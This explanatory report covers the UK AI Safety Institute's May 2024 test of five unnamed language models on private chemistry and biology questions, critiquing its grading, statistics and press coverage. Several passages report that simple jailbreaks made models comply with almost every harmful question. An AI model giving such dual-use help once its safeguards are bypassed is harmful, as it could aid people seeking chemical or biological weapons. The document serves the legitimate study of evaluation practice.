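# The UK AI Safety Institute's May 2024 findings on AI knowledge of chemistry and biology

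## Why a government institute was testing chemistry and biology knowledge, to April 2024

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, published its first technical results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*. Its researchers had asked five large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and several of the models had answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The result is notable because it came from a government rather than a company testing its own product. Models have kept improving since then, and AISI now reports that they have gone far past PhD-level expertise in biology on private question sets of this kind.

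### A testing body without legal powers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. Biology was part of the case for hiring more. The Taskforce's first progress report argued that a system better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats, and that a neutral third party had to do the testing because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By the end of October, its partners included Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that worked on biosecurity, and the research organisation RAND, according to its second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

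In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI and three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The Taskforce had started with £100 million, and ministers promised to continue its 2024 to 2025 funding each year until the end of the decade if the need lasted. The department argued that the state should do this work because tests that touch on national security draw on very sensitive knowledge that only governments could apply. The first item on its list of things to test was "dual-use capabilities", including help with biological and chemical science.

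AISI could test only models that companies chose to share or that were already publicly available. In June 2023, several large AI companies had promised the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models. At Bletchley, a longer list of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined ten governments and the European Union in a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The statement did not oblige any company to hand over a model. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), described a firmer commitment from the same meeting, in which nine leading companies agreed to have governments test their models before release.

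Hogarth reported in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun. By May, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute had tested one frontier model, which Hogarth did not name, before its developer deployed it. But all five models in the April 2024 exercise behind the May update were already on public release, so AISI could in principle have put its chemistry and biology questions to them much as any other customer could.

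AISI was also not a regulator. It could not block a release, and it said it was not responsible for the decisions of the companies whose systems it tested. It described its work as a secondary check and said it did not aim to declare any system safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

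### The misuse concern

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate science and people who intend harm. Someone developing a medicine and someone planning to poison people may need some of the same chemistry, and no one can tell from a question alone which of them is asking. The worry about language models is that a lack of training holds back some would-be attackers, and that a model could partly make up for it by answering technical questions at any hour and at the asker's level.

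The government explained this shortly before the summit in *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper marked as not official policy. It wrote that existing models could give scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions tailored to the user, and had some ability to design experiments and work out why one had failed. It added that a model could also direct experiments if it were connected to laboratory robots, or to a commercial laboratory that takes instructions over the internet.

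The same paper gives most of the reasons for caution about this. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological threat. The effect of current systems on chemical and biological security was "still limited", and significant barriers remained for anyone attempting novel laboratory work, which takes more than knowing what to do. Studies had not controlled for access to existing tools such as web search, so nobody yet knew whether models gave people anything beyond what those tools already provided.

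That last point matters most. It is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. A model adds little to the danger if it supplies facts that a search engine returns in a minute, however expert its answers look, but it may add a good deal if it can spot the mistake in a beginner's plan. The question has since become more pressing. In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), AAP's press release for that report.

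### Four kinds of test

On 9 February 2024 AISI explained how it meant to investigate such risks, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Its work on misuse had two strands, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber attacks, and it listed four kinds of test:

- Automated capability assessments. Researchers write sets of questions relevant to safety, put them to several models and compare the answers. The chemistry and biology test of April 2024 was of this kind, a question-answer evaluation, in which a grader scores each answer against written marking guidance.
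- Red-teaming. Specialists in a field spend time with a model, exploring what it can do and trying to break its safeguards, the measures by which a developer tries to stop it from giving harmful help.
- Human uplift evaluations. Researchers compare what people could achieve with a model against what they could achieve with existing tools such as internet search.
- AI agent evaluations. Researchers give a model tools, such as a web browser, and test how well it makes longer plans and acts on them with little supervision.

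AISI called the question sets "broad but shallow" tools that give a first indication of what a model can do in a field. It said its red-teamers would use the results to decide where to look.

AISI did not explain the phrase in February, but its staff did later. The breadth comes from automatic marking. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that having human experts grade every answer would cost too much and take too long, so AISI had a language model grade them and checked its grading against experts on a smaller sample. This let AISI cover hundreds of questions quickly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, AISI estimated that light automated tests took a few days, while a full round with expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study could take several weeks. It also conceded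 that uplift studies were too laborious to run for every capability of concern.

Such tests are shallow because a correct answer shows that the model can produce the information, but not whether a novice would know to ask for it, understand the reply, or be able to carry it out in a lab. AISI itself said in October that automated tests do not mirror real-world use and that nobody should draw strong claims from them alone.

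Even the modest claim needs something to compare the score with, such as an expert baseline. This is the score of human specialists on the same questions. Baselines can be set in many ways, and the choice changes what it means to beat one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access might represent the upper bound of human ability, while novices with limited time are closer to an ordinary person without the AI system. They add that a human baseline is sometimes not enough, because even if a model's instructions are as good as an expert's, it can remain unclear whether they help people do better at a real task (the model's uplift).

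### What AISI would publish

In the February document, AISI also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It would publish only "a select portion" of its results and withhold anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

There are good reasons to keep test questions confidential. If they circulate, they can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model, and a high score then measures memory. In chemistry and biology, a detailed list of questions with marking guidance might also help someone who wanted to cause harm. But confidentiality makes results hard for outsiders to verify, a problem the department had itself raised in November 2023. It had complained that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that governments and outside parties could not verify the results. It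 had promised "publicly accountable" evaluations in their place. AISI could check the companies to some extent, but the public could not check AISI in the same way because its methods were confidential and it published only selected results. Nor could readers assume that AISI had followed a known procedure, since it had said that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

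### The microbiology result and the coaching result

The document included early findings from work done before the Bletchley summit. One, the direct forerunner of the May update, came from AISI's in-house team, which looked at how a set of language models performed on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The score rose by 55 percentage points, while chance in the selection of the 101 questions could plausibly move a 60% score by only about ten points either way. The result is strong evidence that models were improving fast on one fixed set of questions. AISI used it in roughly that way, to support its view that future models would probably be much more capable in the fields it was watching.

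The microbiology figure is close to useless as a measure of danger or expertise, because AISI left out nearly everything needed to interpret it. There is no expert baseline, so 60% might be better than a working microbiologist would score, or far worse. AISI named none of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or tell whether the first and last points came from similar products. It also did not give the format of the questions. A score of 5% is well below the 25% expected from blind guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options, so the questions may have required written answers, or early models may have failed to give usable ones, but this is guesswork. AISI did not say how hard the questions were or whether they had ever been public. When it introduced the summit demonstrations, it warned that their purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research", and the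 microbiology figure is best read with the same caution.

AISI also reported that in many cases web search and language models gave people broadly the same level of information, though the models were sometimes faster. For some specific uses, it found cases where a model could coach users and help them troubleshoot, which might give uplift beyond web search. It added that models were also frequently wrong, and so might leave a novice less capable than before.

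This finding relates to the gap that the government's discussion paper had pointed out three months earlier. It is more interesting than the microbiology score because it concerns what a person gets out of the exchange, but it is also vaguer. AISI gave no figures, did not say how many people or tasks it had studied, and did not name the field in which the coaching occurred, so the finding may or may not concern chemistry and biology. It remains a hypothesis that good coaching and confident errors have opposite effects, with no estimate of which was larger.

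### GPQA and questions that web search cannot settle

A question set can come closer to measuring uplift if its questions are ones that a search engine does not help with. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, takes this approach, and its full title includes the term "Google-proof". AISI named GPQA as the model for optimising its own chemistry and biology questions.

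On the 198 hardest questions, a subset known as GPQA Diamond, people with PhDs in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The 31-point gap roughly measures how much training adds beyond what people can find by searching. An outsider using a model that scores as well as the specialists can therefore get answers they could not easily have looked up, which is closer to uplift than a good score on textbook facts would be. The experts still missed about a third of the questions, so an expert baseline on material this difficult can be well below full marks.

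GPQA is no longer a useful comparison between models and people. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that several models matched or exceeded experts on GPQA's biology questions. Artificial Analysis now lists a top score of 96.3% on the Diamond subset, and Vals AI says in *GPQA Diamond* that it has stopped running that subset on new models because scores have saturated.

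GPQA is multiple choice, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer by ruling out the others. AISI instead asked models to answer in open text, which is closer to how people use a chatbot but much harder to mark.

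## How the April 2024 test was run and what it found

Hogarth called the April 2024 test a "baseline evaluations exercise" in AISI's fourth progress report. AISI gave the five models colour names (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow) and disclosed only that major laboratories had released them, so outsiders cannot tell which product a result belongs to or whether the five included the best model available that month. AISI put the chemistry and biology questions to all five models, but gave some tests in other fields only to the more capable ones.

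### The questions

Specialists wrote the 600-odd private questions, which covered knowledge and skills that AISI considered particularly relevant to security. AISI's May update sorts them into four areas:

| Area | What a correct answer draws on | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Biology | Textbooks and widely available web pages | Two answered each question |
| Advanced Biology | Specific biology papers or laboratory experience | Eleven, who each answered a subset |
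| Advanced Chemistry | Specific chemistry papers or laboratory experience | Three answered each question |
| Automating Biology | Detailed understanding of laboratory robots, or of commercial laboratories that work to remote instructions | Three answered each question |

A good score on Basic Biology is weak evidence of uplift, since a patient person could look up most of the answers. Scores in the other three areas are more informative, because those answers are in particular papers or known to people who have done the work.

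AISI wrote the questions to resemble requests for help with scientific work, some from novices looking for information and others from experts who want to work faster. The novice questions are hard because they often contain a misconception that the model has to notice to answer correctly. To give an example that is not from the test, a model asked which antibiotic works best against flu should explain that antibiotics do not work on viruses instead of naming a drug. The difficulty of the expert questions comes from niche topics or heavy jargon. AISI did not publish a sample question or the proportion of novice and expert questions.

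In a September 2024 post, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in more detail how AISI writes and marks such questions, though its practice in April may have differed. They report that question writers often make questions sound like an exam, when the aim is to copy what a real user would ask. AISI typically put a question through two or three rounds of trial answers and revision before using it.

The models answered in free text, and by September their answers were typically 100 to 400 words long. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so AISI ran the April test five times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in any single answer, but five runs of 600 questions are less informative than 3,000 different questions would be, because a question that happens to suit one model suits it in every run. The average also reflects a typical answer,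 so someone who asks repeatedly and can recognise a good answer may get better results.

AISI did not report how it prompted the models in the chemistry and biology test, or whether they could search the web. Prompting can affect scores a good deal. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe tuning the prompts and settings separately for each model on one set of questions and scoring it on another, to estimate the most a skilled user could get out of it. If AISI did less tuning than this in April, the models' scores may be too low.

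### The experts

The human baseline came from people with PhDs or relevant work experience in chemistry or biology, so some of the "PhD-level" experts may not have had a PhD. They already knew the question format, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. These are better than exam conditions, and they make the human baseline harder for the models to match.

Few experts took part. AISI doesn't make clear whether the same two people answered every Basic Biology question or different pairs answered different questions. If it was the same two, the baseline for that area is the average of two people. Advanced Biology had more experts, but each saw only part of the question set. AISI's chart also gives separate question counts for models and experts, so the two groups may not have been asked exactly the same questions.

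Experts also need a reason to try. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that paying a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one can backfire. When a question looked too hard, some people typed a brief wrong answer and moved on, which is rational if the base rate is guaranteed and the bonus is unlikely. AISI found that working with people it had known for a long time helped somewhat. For large experiments, it also asked colleagues to look for ways to collect the money without doing the work.

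AISI did not disclose how it paid the April experts, how it recruited them or how much of the hour they used. If some experts skipped hard questions, the baseline was too low and the models looked better than they should have. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to disclose all three because a poorly motivated sample can lead readers to overstate the risk from a model.

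### The automated grader

Marking free-text answers requires written guidance. In AISI's later practice, this guidance defines what counts as correct, partially correct and incorrect for each question. The partially correct grade distinguishes a model that gets close to the right answer from one that is far off. The question also has to ask for everything the guidance requires. If the guidance requires two items from a list of five but the question doesn't ask for two, a sound answer that gives one will lose marks unfairly.

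A language model then graded the answers using the guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published a sample of its instructions. The model has to treat the guidance as exhaustive and add nothing from its own knowledge, but it should accept synonyms and longer descriptions that mean the same thing. It reasons step by step before grading. The instructions describe every answer as written by a scientist, so they do not reveal whether a person or a model wrote it.

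The sample instructions also have a fourth grade for refusals, while the April chart has only three grades. AISI did not explain how it counted refusals in April. The questions were chosen for their relevance to security, so a model might refuse some that it could answer correctly. Counting those refusals as incorrect answers would understate its knowledge.

AISI adjusted the grader until it agreed better with human experts, then checked it on answers it had set aside. In less than 1% of cases, the grader marked an answer correct that the experts had marked incorrect. This suggests that models rarely got full credit for wrong answers, the worst kind of grading error. But the figure does not cover answers that the experts considered partially correct and the grader marked fully correct, which would also inflate a score. AISI also did not say how many answers it used in the check. In September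 it typically had experts mark 50 answers from each new model on each question set. A batch of that size could not establish an error rate below 1%, because even with no errors in 50 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

Agreement across all three grades was weaker. AISI measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck:

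$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of answers that both graders graded the same, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed.

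Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and humans, and 0.8 between humans themselves. AISI did not publish the chance agreement, so nobody can convert these figures into raw agreement exactly, but an illustration gives the scale. Suppose that chance agreement was 40%. (Two graders who each marked half of the answers correct, 30% partially correct and 20% incorrect, without regard to what the answers contained, would agree 38% of the time.) Rearranging the formula gives:

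- Automated grader and human: 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.71, or about 71% raw agreement.
- Human and human: 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.88, or 88% raw agreement.

In this illustration, the automated grader and a human would agree on 71% of answers, and two humans would agree on 88%. Assuming chance agreement of 50% instead of 40% would change these figures only slightly, to 76% and 90%.

AISI attributed the weaker agreement to differences over what counted as "partial" completion, and said it had improved the grader since the test. By September it was using a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ordered grades, and typically saw values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets. The grader had probably improved, though the two statistics are not directly comparable.

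When comparing models with experts, the direction of the graders' disagreement matters more than its size. Random errors make every score less precise, but a grader that consistently prefers one style of answer favours whichever group writes that way. A year later, AISI researchers Dubois, Coppock and colleagues noted in *Skewed Score* (2025) that agreement statistics cannot separate noise from bias, and that earlier studies had found automated graders favouring longer answers, and machine-written text over human-written text. In their simulated example, human and automated graders appear to disagree badly, but most of the disagreement disappears after correcting for the humans' tendency to give higher marks.

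Either preference would have helped the models in April if they wrote longer answers than the experts, as chatbots tend to do. AISI did not report a check for this in the May update. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote in September that they had compared the share of answers humans marked correct with the share the grader marked correct, and had not found graders favouring their own outputs. This is somewhat reassuring, but graders could have other biases.

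### The results

Every model answered some questions correctly in all four areas, and Basic Biology was the easiest. AISI presented the scores for each area only in a chart, without giving percentages in the text for the models or the experts. It reported that most of the models (Red, Purple and Blue) performed similarly to the experts, with Yellow and Green as the exceptions.

AISI based these verdicts on an ordinal mixed effects regression. "Ordinal" means that the method uses the order of the three grades without assuming that the step from incorrect to partial is as large as the step from partial to correct. "Mixed effects" means that it can allow for other sources of variation, such as some questions being harder than others, though AISI did not list the ones it included. In the common version that Dubois and colleagues explain, each answer has an underlying quality $\phi$, and cutpoints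 $c_j$ divide the scale of quality into grades:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{grade} \le j) = c_j - \phi$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The regression estimates the effect size, which is how far $\phi$ shifts when an answer comes from a given model instead of an expert. As an invented example, suppose experts' answers were 50% correct, 30% partially correct and 20% incorrect. A model whose answers were half a unit lower in quality would get about 38% correct, 33% partially correct and 29% incorrect. In its text, AISI published p-values for only the two exceptions and did not publish any of the shifts. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

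Yellow's answers were "incomplete" or "partially complete" more often than those of the other models or the experts, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the result depends partly on the "partial" grade, where the grader and human experts agreed least. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the grader treated Yellow's style of answer, which the p-value does not account for.

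Green was, in AISI's words, "marginally weaker" than the experts, with a p-value below 0.05. This is weak evidence of a difference. If AISI made five independent comparisons, one for each model, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no model truly differed from the experts. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question on how evaluators handled multiple comparisons, and AISI did not mention correcting for them. Yellow's result would easily remain significant after a correction, but Green's might not.

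Results also varied by topic. On Advanced Biology questions about ideation, or coming up with experimental approaches, Purple did better than the experts. AISI said it combined very specific knowledge with creativity, and noted that it had suggested particular versions of CRISPR, a gene-editing technology. On questions about writing code for laboratory robots, models did worse than the experts, partly because they sometimes made up the names of functions, the ready-made commands used in a program. Code that calls a nonexistent function will normally fail when run, so a user would find out about this kind of mistake.

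The ideation result is the most striking in the section, since coming up with experiments is closer to research than recalling facts is. It is also among the least well supported, because AISI gave no score, number of questions or p-value for it. It also came from what AISI called "a deeper analysis", and anyone who checks enough combinations of model and topic will find some in which the model comes out ahead by luck.

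### Whether the models were really similar to the experts

AISI's conclusion that most models performed similarly to experts appears to rest on the regression, in which three models did not differ significantly from experts. A non-significant result does not establish that the models and experts were equal. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so a high one cannot be evidence for that assumption. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers contain this mistake about their non-significant results.

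An equivalence test is a standard way to show that two groups are close. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then run two tests, one in each direction, to rule out a difference that large. Halsey illustrates this with invented data on deer heart rates, where a difference of less than ten beats a minute is too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which many researchers would report as no difference. But in one version of the example, one of the two equivalence tests fails, so a difference large enough to matter is still possible and more data are needed.

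AISI could have set the smallest gap that would matter, such as ten percentage points, and tested whether the real gap was smaller. It did not report such a test or name a threshold. Dubois and colleagues recommend much the same approach for deciding whether an automated grader is practically equivalent to a human one, so AISI's researchers were using the idea by 2025.

If a model and the experts each gave one answer to 150 questions, about a quarter of the set, and each got around half right, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be roughly 11 percentage points either way. A gap smaller than that could have gone unnoticed. With all 600 questions, the margin would be about 6 points, and AISI's repeated answers would narrow it a little further.

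That calculation treats the experts as perfectly representative of their profession, but there were too few of them for that. If individual biologists' scores typically differed from the average biologist's by ten points, the average of two biologists would typically be off by about seven points, and the average of eleven by about three. Only testing more experts, not adding questions, would reduce this error. AISI did not report whether its regression allowed for it. The safest reading is therefore that the models did about as well as these particular experts.

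The test would probably still have revealed a very large gap. On GPQA, specialists beat skilled outsiders by 31 points, and the regression should have detected a similar lead by the April experts over Red, Purple and Blue. The test is therefore good evidence that these three public models were not far behind people with relevant training, a web browser and up to an hour per question, though it cannot show that they were level. A model could match experts and still get most answers wrong, since the expert averages AISI published in 2025 were 48% for its chemistry question set and 38% for its biology set.

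AISI could have settled some of this by printing the scores and their margins of error in the text. McCaslin and colleagues ask for both, for humans as well as models, because readers otherwise cannot tell a real similarity from noise. Their standard came out 15 months after the May update, but AISI had already met parts of it, such as describing the question format and comparing its automated grader with human graders. Companies have left similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from three developers that used versions of the same virology test. The reports for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4 gave human scores without confidence intervals, and the report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores. None of the three included an example question.

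## How the findings were presented, reported and criticised, May 2024

AISI published the May update on a Monday, the day before the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024 as the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. On the same day, AISI also announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart and its first overseas office, due to open in San Francisco that summer. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page featured the office but had no separate entry for the test results.

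Hogarth presented the results as the start of a new phase. In AISI's fourth progress report, he wrote that the institute had spent a year building its team "and now we ship", and he listed government safety testing as the first of three products. He summarised the findings without mentioning PhDs or experts, writing that models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields but struggled in others, and that they were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

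Hogarth's statement to the press did not mention chemistry or biology. *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* (Landi, 2024) quotes him as saying that AISI was sharing details of its model testing with the public for the first time, and that the results were "only a small portion" of its approach. The only specific finding he mentioned was the "lack of robustness" of existing safeguards.

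### AISI's caveats and promised follow-up

AISI put most of its caveats in a section on future plans at the end of the post. The summary at the top gave the expert-level result without them.

Two caveats were that the results were only a snapshot of what models could do and that the chemistry and biology tests had "focused on knowledge retrieval". The second slightly understates the tests' scope, since some questions asked for experimental ideas or robot code. But no model had to carry a scientific project through several stages, notice that a step had failed and recover. Other tests in the same update suggest that this omission matters. The Purple and Blue models, which did about as well as the experts on science questions, completed 20 to 40% of computer tasks that take a specialist less than an hour, and none of the much longer ones. AISI found that on long tasks models made good initial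 plans, but did not test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes. Those tasks were mostly software engineering, so they are only indirect evidence about laboratory work.

AISI also warned that models might behave differently in real use, where people might interact with them in ways it had not anticipated and cause harms its tests could not capture. The science scores could therefore understate the danger, although the point about retrieval is a reason to think they overstate it.

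AISI said its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". In an October 2024 post on its early lessons, which refers back to the May results, AISI explained that it thought the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

AISI promised four kinds of follow-up that bear on chemistry and biology:

- Longer scientific tasks, to test planning and execution. Some would resemble capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which finding a hidden piece of text proves that the solver has succeeded.
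- Human uplift studies run as randomised controlled trials.
- Work with government experts to assess directly the capabilities that matter most to national security.
- An external advisory panel to peer review future publications, in addition to checks by AISI's research directors and government experts.

The uplift studies were the most important of these, because they would measure how much a model helps people, which question-answer scores can only suggest. AISI said it was already running them but gave no sample sizes or completion dates. It was still setting up the review panel, so the panel had presumably not reviewed the May update.

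### Why weak safeguards made the knowledge result more important

AISI reported safeguards results for four models, including Red, Purple and Blue, the three that had performed similarly to the experts. It found that, under simple attacks, all four complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. An expert-level model is less worrying if it reliably refuses to help people who intend harm, but these models did not refuse reliably.

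An attack could in principle make a model comply but ruin its answers. AISI checked for this using harmless questions about similar subjects and did not see a substantial drop in correctness. It did not use the harmful questions because it had no reportable correct answers for them, so the accuracy of the harmful answers is a reasonable inference that AISI did not test directly.

Better safeguards would have solved only part of the problem. The chemistry and biology questions resembled ordinary requests for help with scientific work, so someone who can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions may not need a jailbreak. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use to students and researchers.

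### Press coverage

Journalists mostly wrote about the safeguards or the new office. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, Cybersecurity Dive and the Scottish magazine Holyrood led with weak safeguards. Holyrood's report, *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024), covered the science result in one clause. Landi's report, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* and National Technology News' *UK AI Safety Institute to open US office* led with the office. The exception was Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, which reprinted AISI's summary with chemistry and biology at the top.

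| Report | Main story | Chemistry and biology result | Caveats passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | New office | One sentence, about "several" models | Snapshot; real use may differ; no verdict of safe or unsafe |
| Landi | New office | Half a sentence, about "several" models | Results are a first selection |
| National Technology News | New office | A phrase, without "several" | Results are a selection |
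| Tech.eu | Test results | AISI's own wording | Results are partial; model versions unknown |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Weak safeguards | Mentions the test but not the result | None |
| Engadget | Weak safeguards | No mention | None |
| Villegas | Weak safeguards | One clause, about "the LLMs" | None |

Holyrood omitted the word "several", so its readers would think that all five models had expert-level knowledge, although AISI had reported that Yellow and Green did worse than the experts. Press reports also tended to leave out how AISI had made the comparison. National Technology News wrote of models "demonstrating PhD-level knowledge in chemistry and biology", which is a broader claim than AISI's finding, based on comparing the models' answers to one set of questions with those of a small group of specialists.

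None of the seven reports in the table mentioned that the science tests had focused on retrieval, or that models sometimes did worse than experts, as with code for laboratory robots. AISI was partly responsible, because its summary omitted both points. Tech.eu, for example, reproduced the summary accurately and so omitted them too.

Leading with safeguards was defensible, because they had failed almost completely and a reader could understand that without knowing how AISI had recruited its experts or marked their answers. But none of the seven reports mentioned that the models that gave expert-level answers were among those whose safeguards simple attacks could defeat.

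### What anonymity protected and what it hid

AISI did not explain in the May update why it withheld the models' names. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Billy Perrigo reported that the institute often kept results private, citing security and intellectual property. Intellectual property is a weak reason here, since all five models were already in public use. Security is a better reason, because some models gave harmful answers without any attack, and naming them would have told people with bad intentions which to use.

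AISI also had a practical reason to keep the models anonymous, because a company that expected an embarrassing public score might be less willing to share its next model before release. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. This also meant that AISI depended on the goodwill of the companies it was checking.

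Because AISI did not name the models, outside scientists could not put similar questions to them, compare AISI's results with the developers' own, or check whether AISI had tested the best models available. Even with the names, nobody could have repeated the test, because the questions were private too. Tech.eu pointed out that outsiders did not know whether AISI had used the latest versions, and quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was almost certainly right, because the companies announced both in mid-May and AISI had run its tests in April.

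Infosecurity Magazine called the models in the safeguards test four of the "most used" chatbots, but AISI had not said how widely people used them.

The colour names still let readers follow one model from test to test. AISI also gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, so developers knew about any problems AISI had found. But the public could not tell whether they had fixed them. In January 2025, TIME reported that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

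### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the best-developed criticism from the time, *Safety first?* (2024), on 17 May, three days before the results. *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI testing, and with experts on safety in sectors such as pharmaceuticals. Because it came before the chemistry and biology findings, it addresses only AISI's general approach. Computer Weekly reported it alongside AISI's caveats, which answer some of its points better than others.

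The Ada Lovelace Institute argued first that tests are easy to game, because a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests on which it does well. AISI avoided much of this problem by using private questions and choosing the tests itself. In its cyber security tests, it also found similar scores on public and private problems, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised published solutions. But AISI chose which results to publish, so selection was still possible at that stage.

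The second argument was that AISI might test one version of a model while the public gets another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute warned would be a "bait-and-switch". Small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. Testing models already in public use reduces this risk but does not remove it, because developers keep changing their products after release. AISI acknowledged the problem by calling its results a snapshot, but did not solve it. It also anonymised the models, so readers could not tell whether a tested version was still in use.

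The third argument was that safety depends on context. Drug regulators know roughly who will take a medicine and for what, but a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on testing products where people would use them. Hogarth partly agreed. He wrote in the fourth progress report that many risks would come from how people deployed a model rather than from the model itself, and the uplift studies that AISI was already running would involve real users.

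This third argument is weaker against the chemistry and biology test than against a general claim of safety. The test checked for knowledge that someone might misuse. It makes sense to look for this in the model, because if a model has that knowledge, many products built on it could supply it. Whether the knowledge leads to harm depends on context, including the user's skill and access to a laboratory.

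The last objection, which AISI's caveats did not answer, was about its legal powers. AISI relied on voluntary access, usually by sending prompts to a model over the internet, and could not inspect the model's training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Hogarth, by contrast, wrote on 20 May of "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. The two accounts are compatible, since he reported only one completed test of that kind. The model tested was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later described pre-release tests of three models, and of these only Gemini Ultra was launched before May 2024.

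AISI also could not block a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing drugs to the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It called for laws giving AISI and other regulators access to models and their training data, and the power to keep unsafe products off the market. It expected this to be expensive, noting that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

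The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee shared the concern about access. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, it wrote that testing models already on the market was clearly worthwhile, but that the reported difficulty in getting future models was, if accurate, "a major concern". It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and regulators' existing powers proved insufficient. The government was in less of a hurry to legislate. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, had told Tech.eu shortly before the results came out that legislation would come "eventually" and that testing would inform it.

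## What later testing showed, late 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, six months after the May update, US AISI and UK AISI published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI was the UK institute's American counterpart, and both had access to the model before Anthropic released it that October. The American half of the biology testing used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. US AISI chose five of its eight sections, and on three of them the model did clearly worse than experts:

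| Section | Task | Questions | Model compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Interpret and edit DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better, with tools |
| TableQA | Read tables in biology papers | 244 | Similar |
| FigQA | Interpret figures in biology papers | 181 | Worse |
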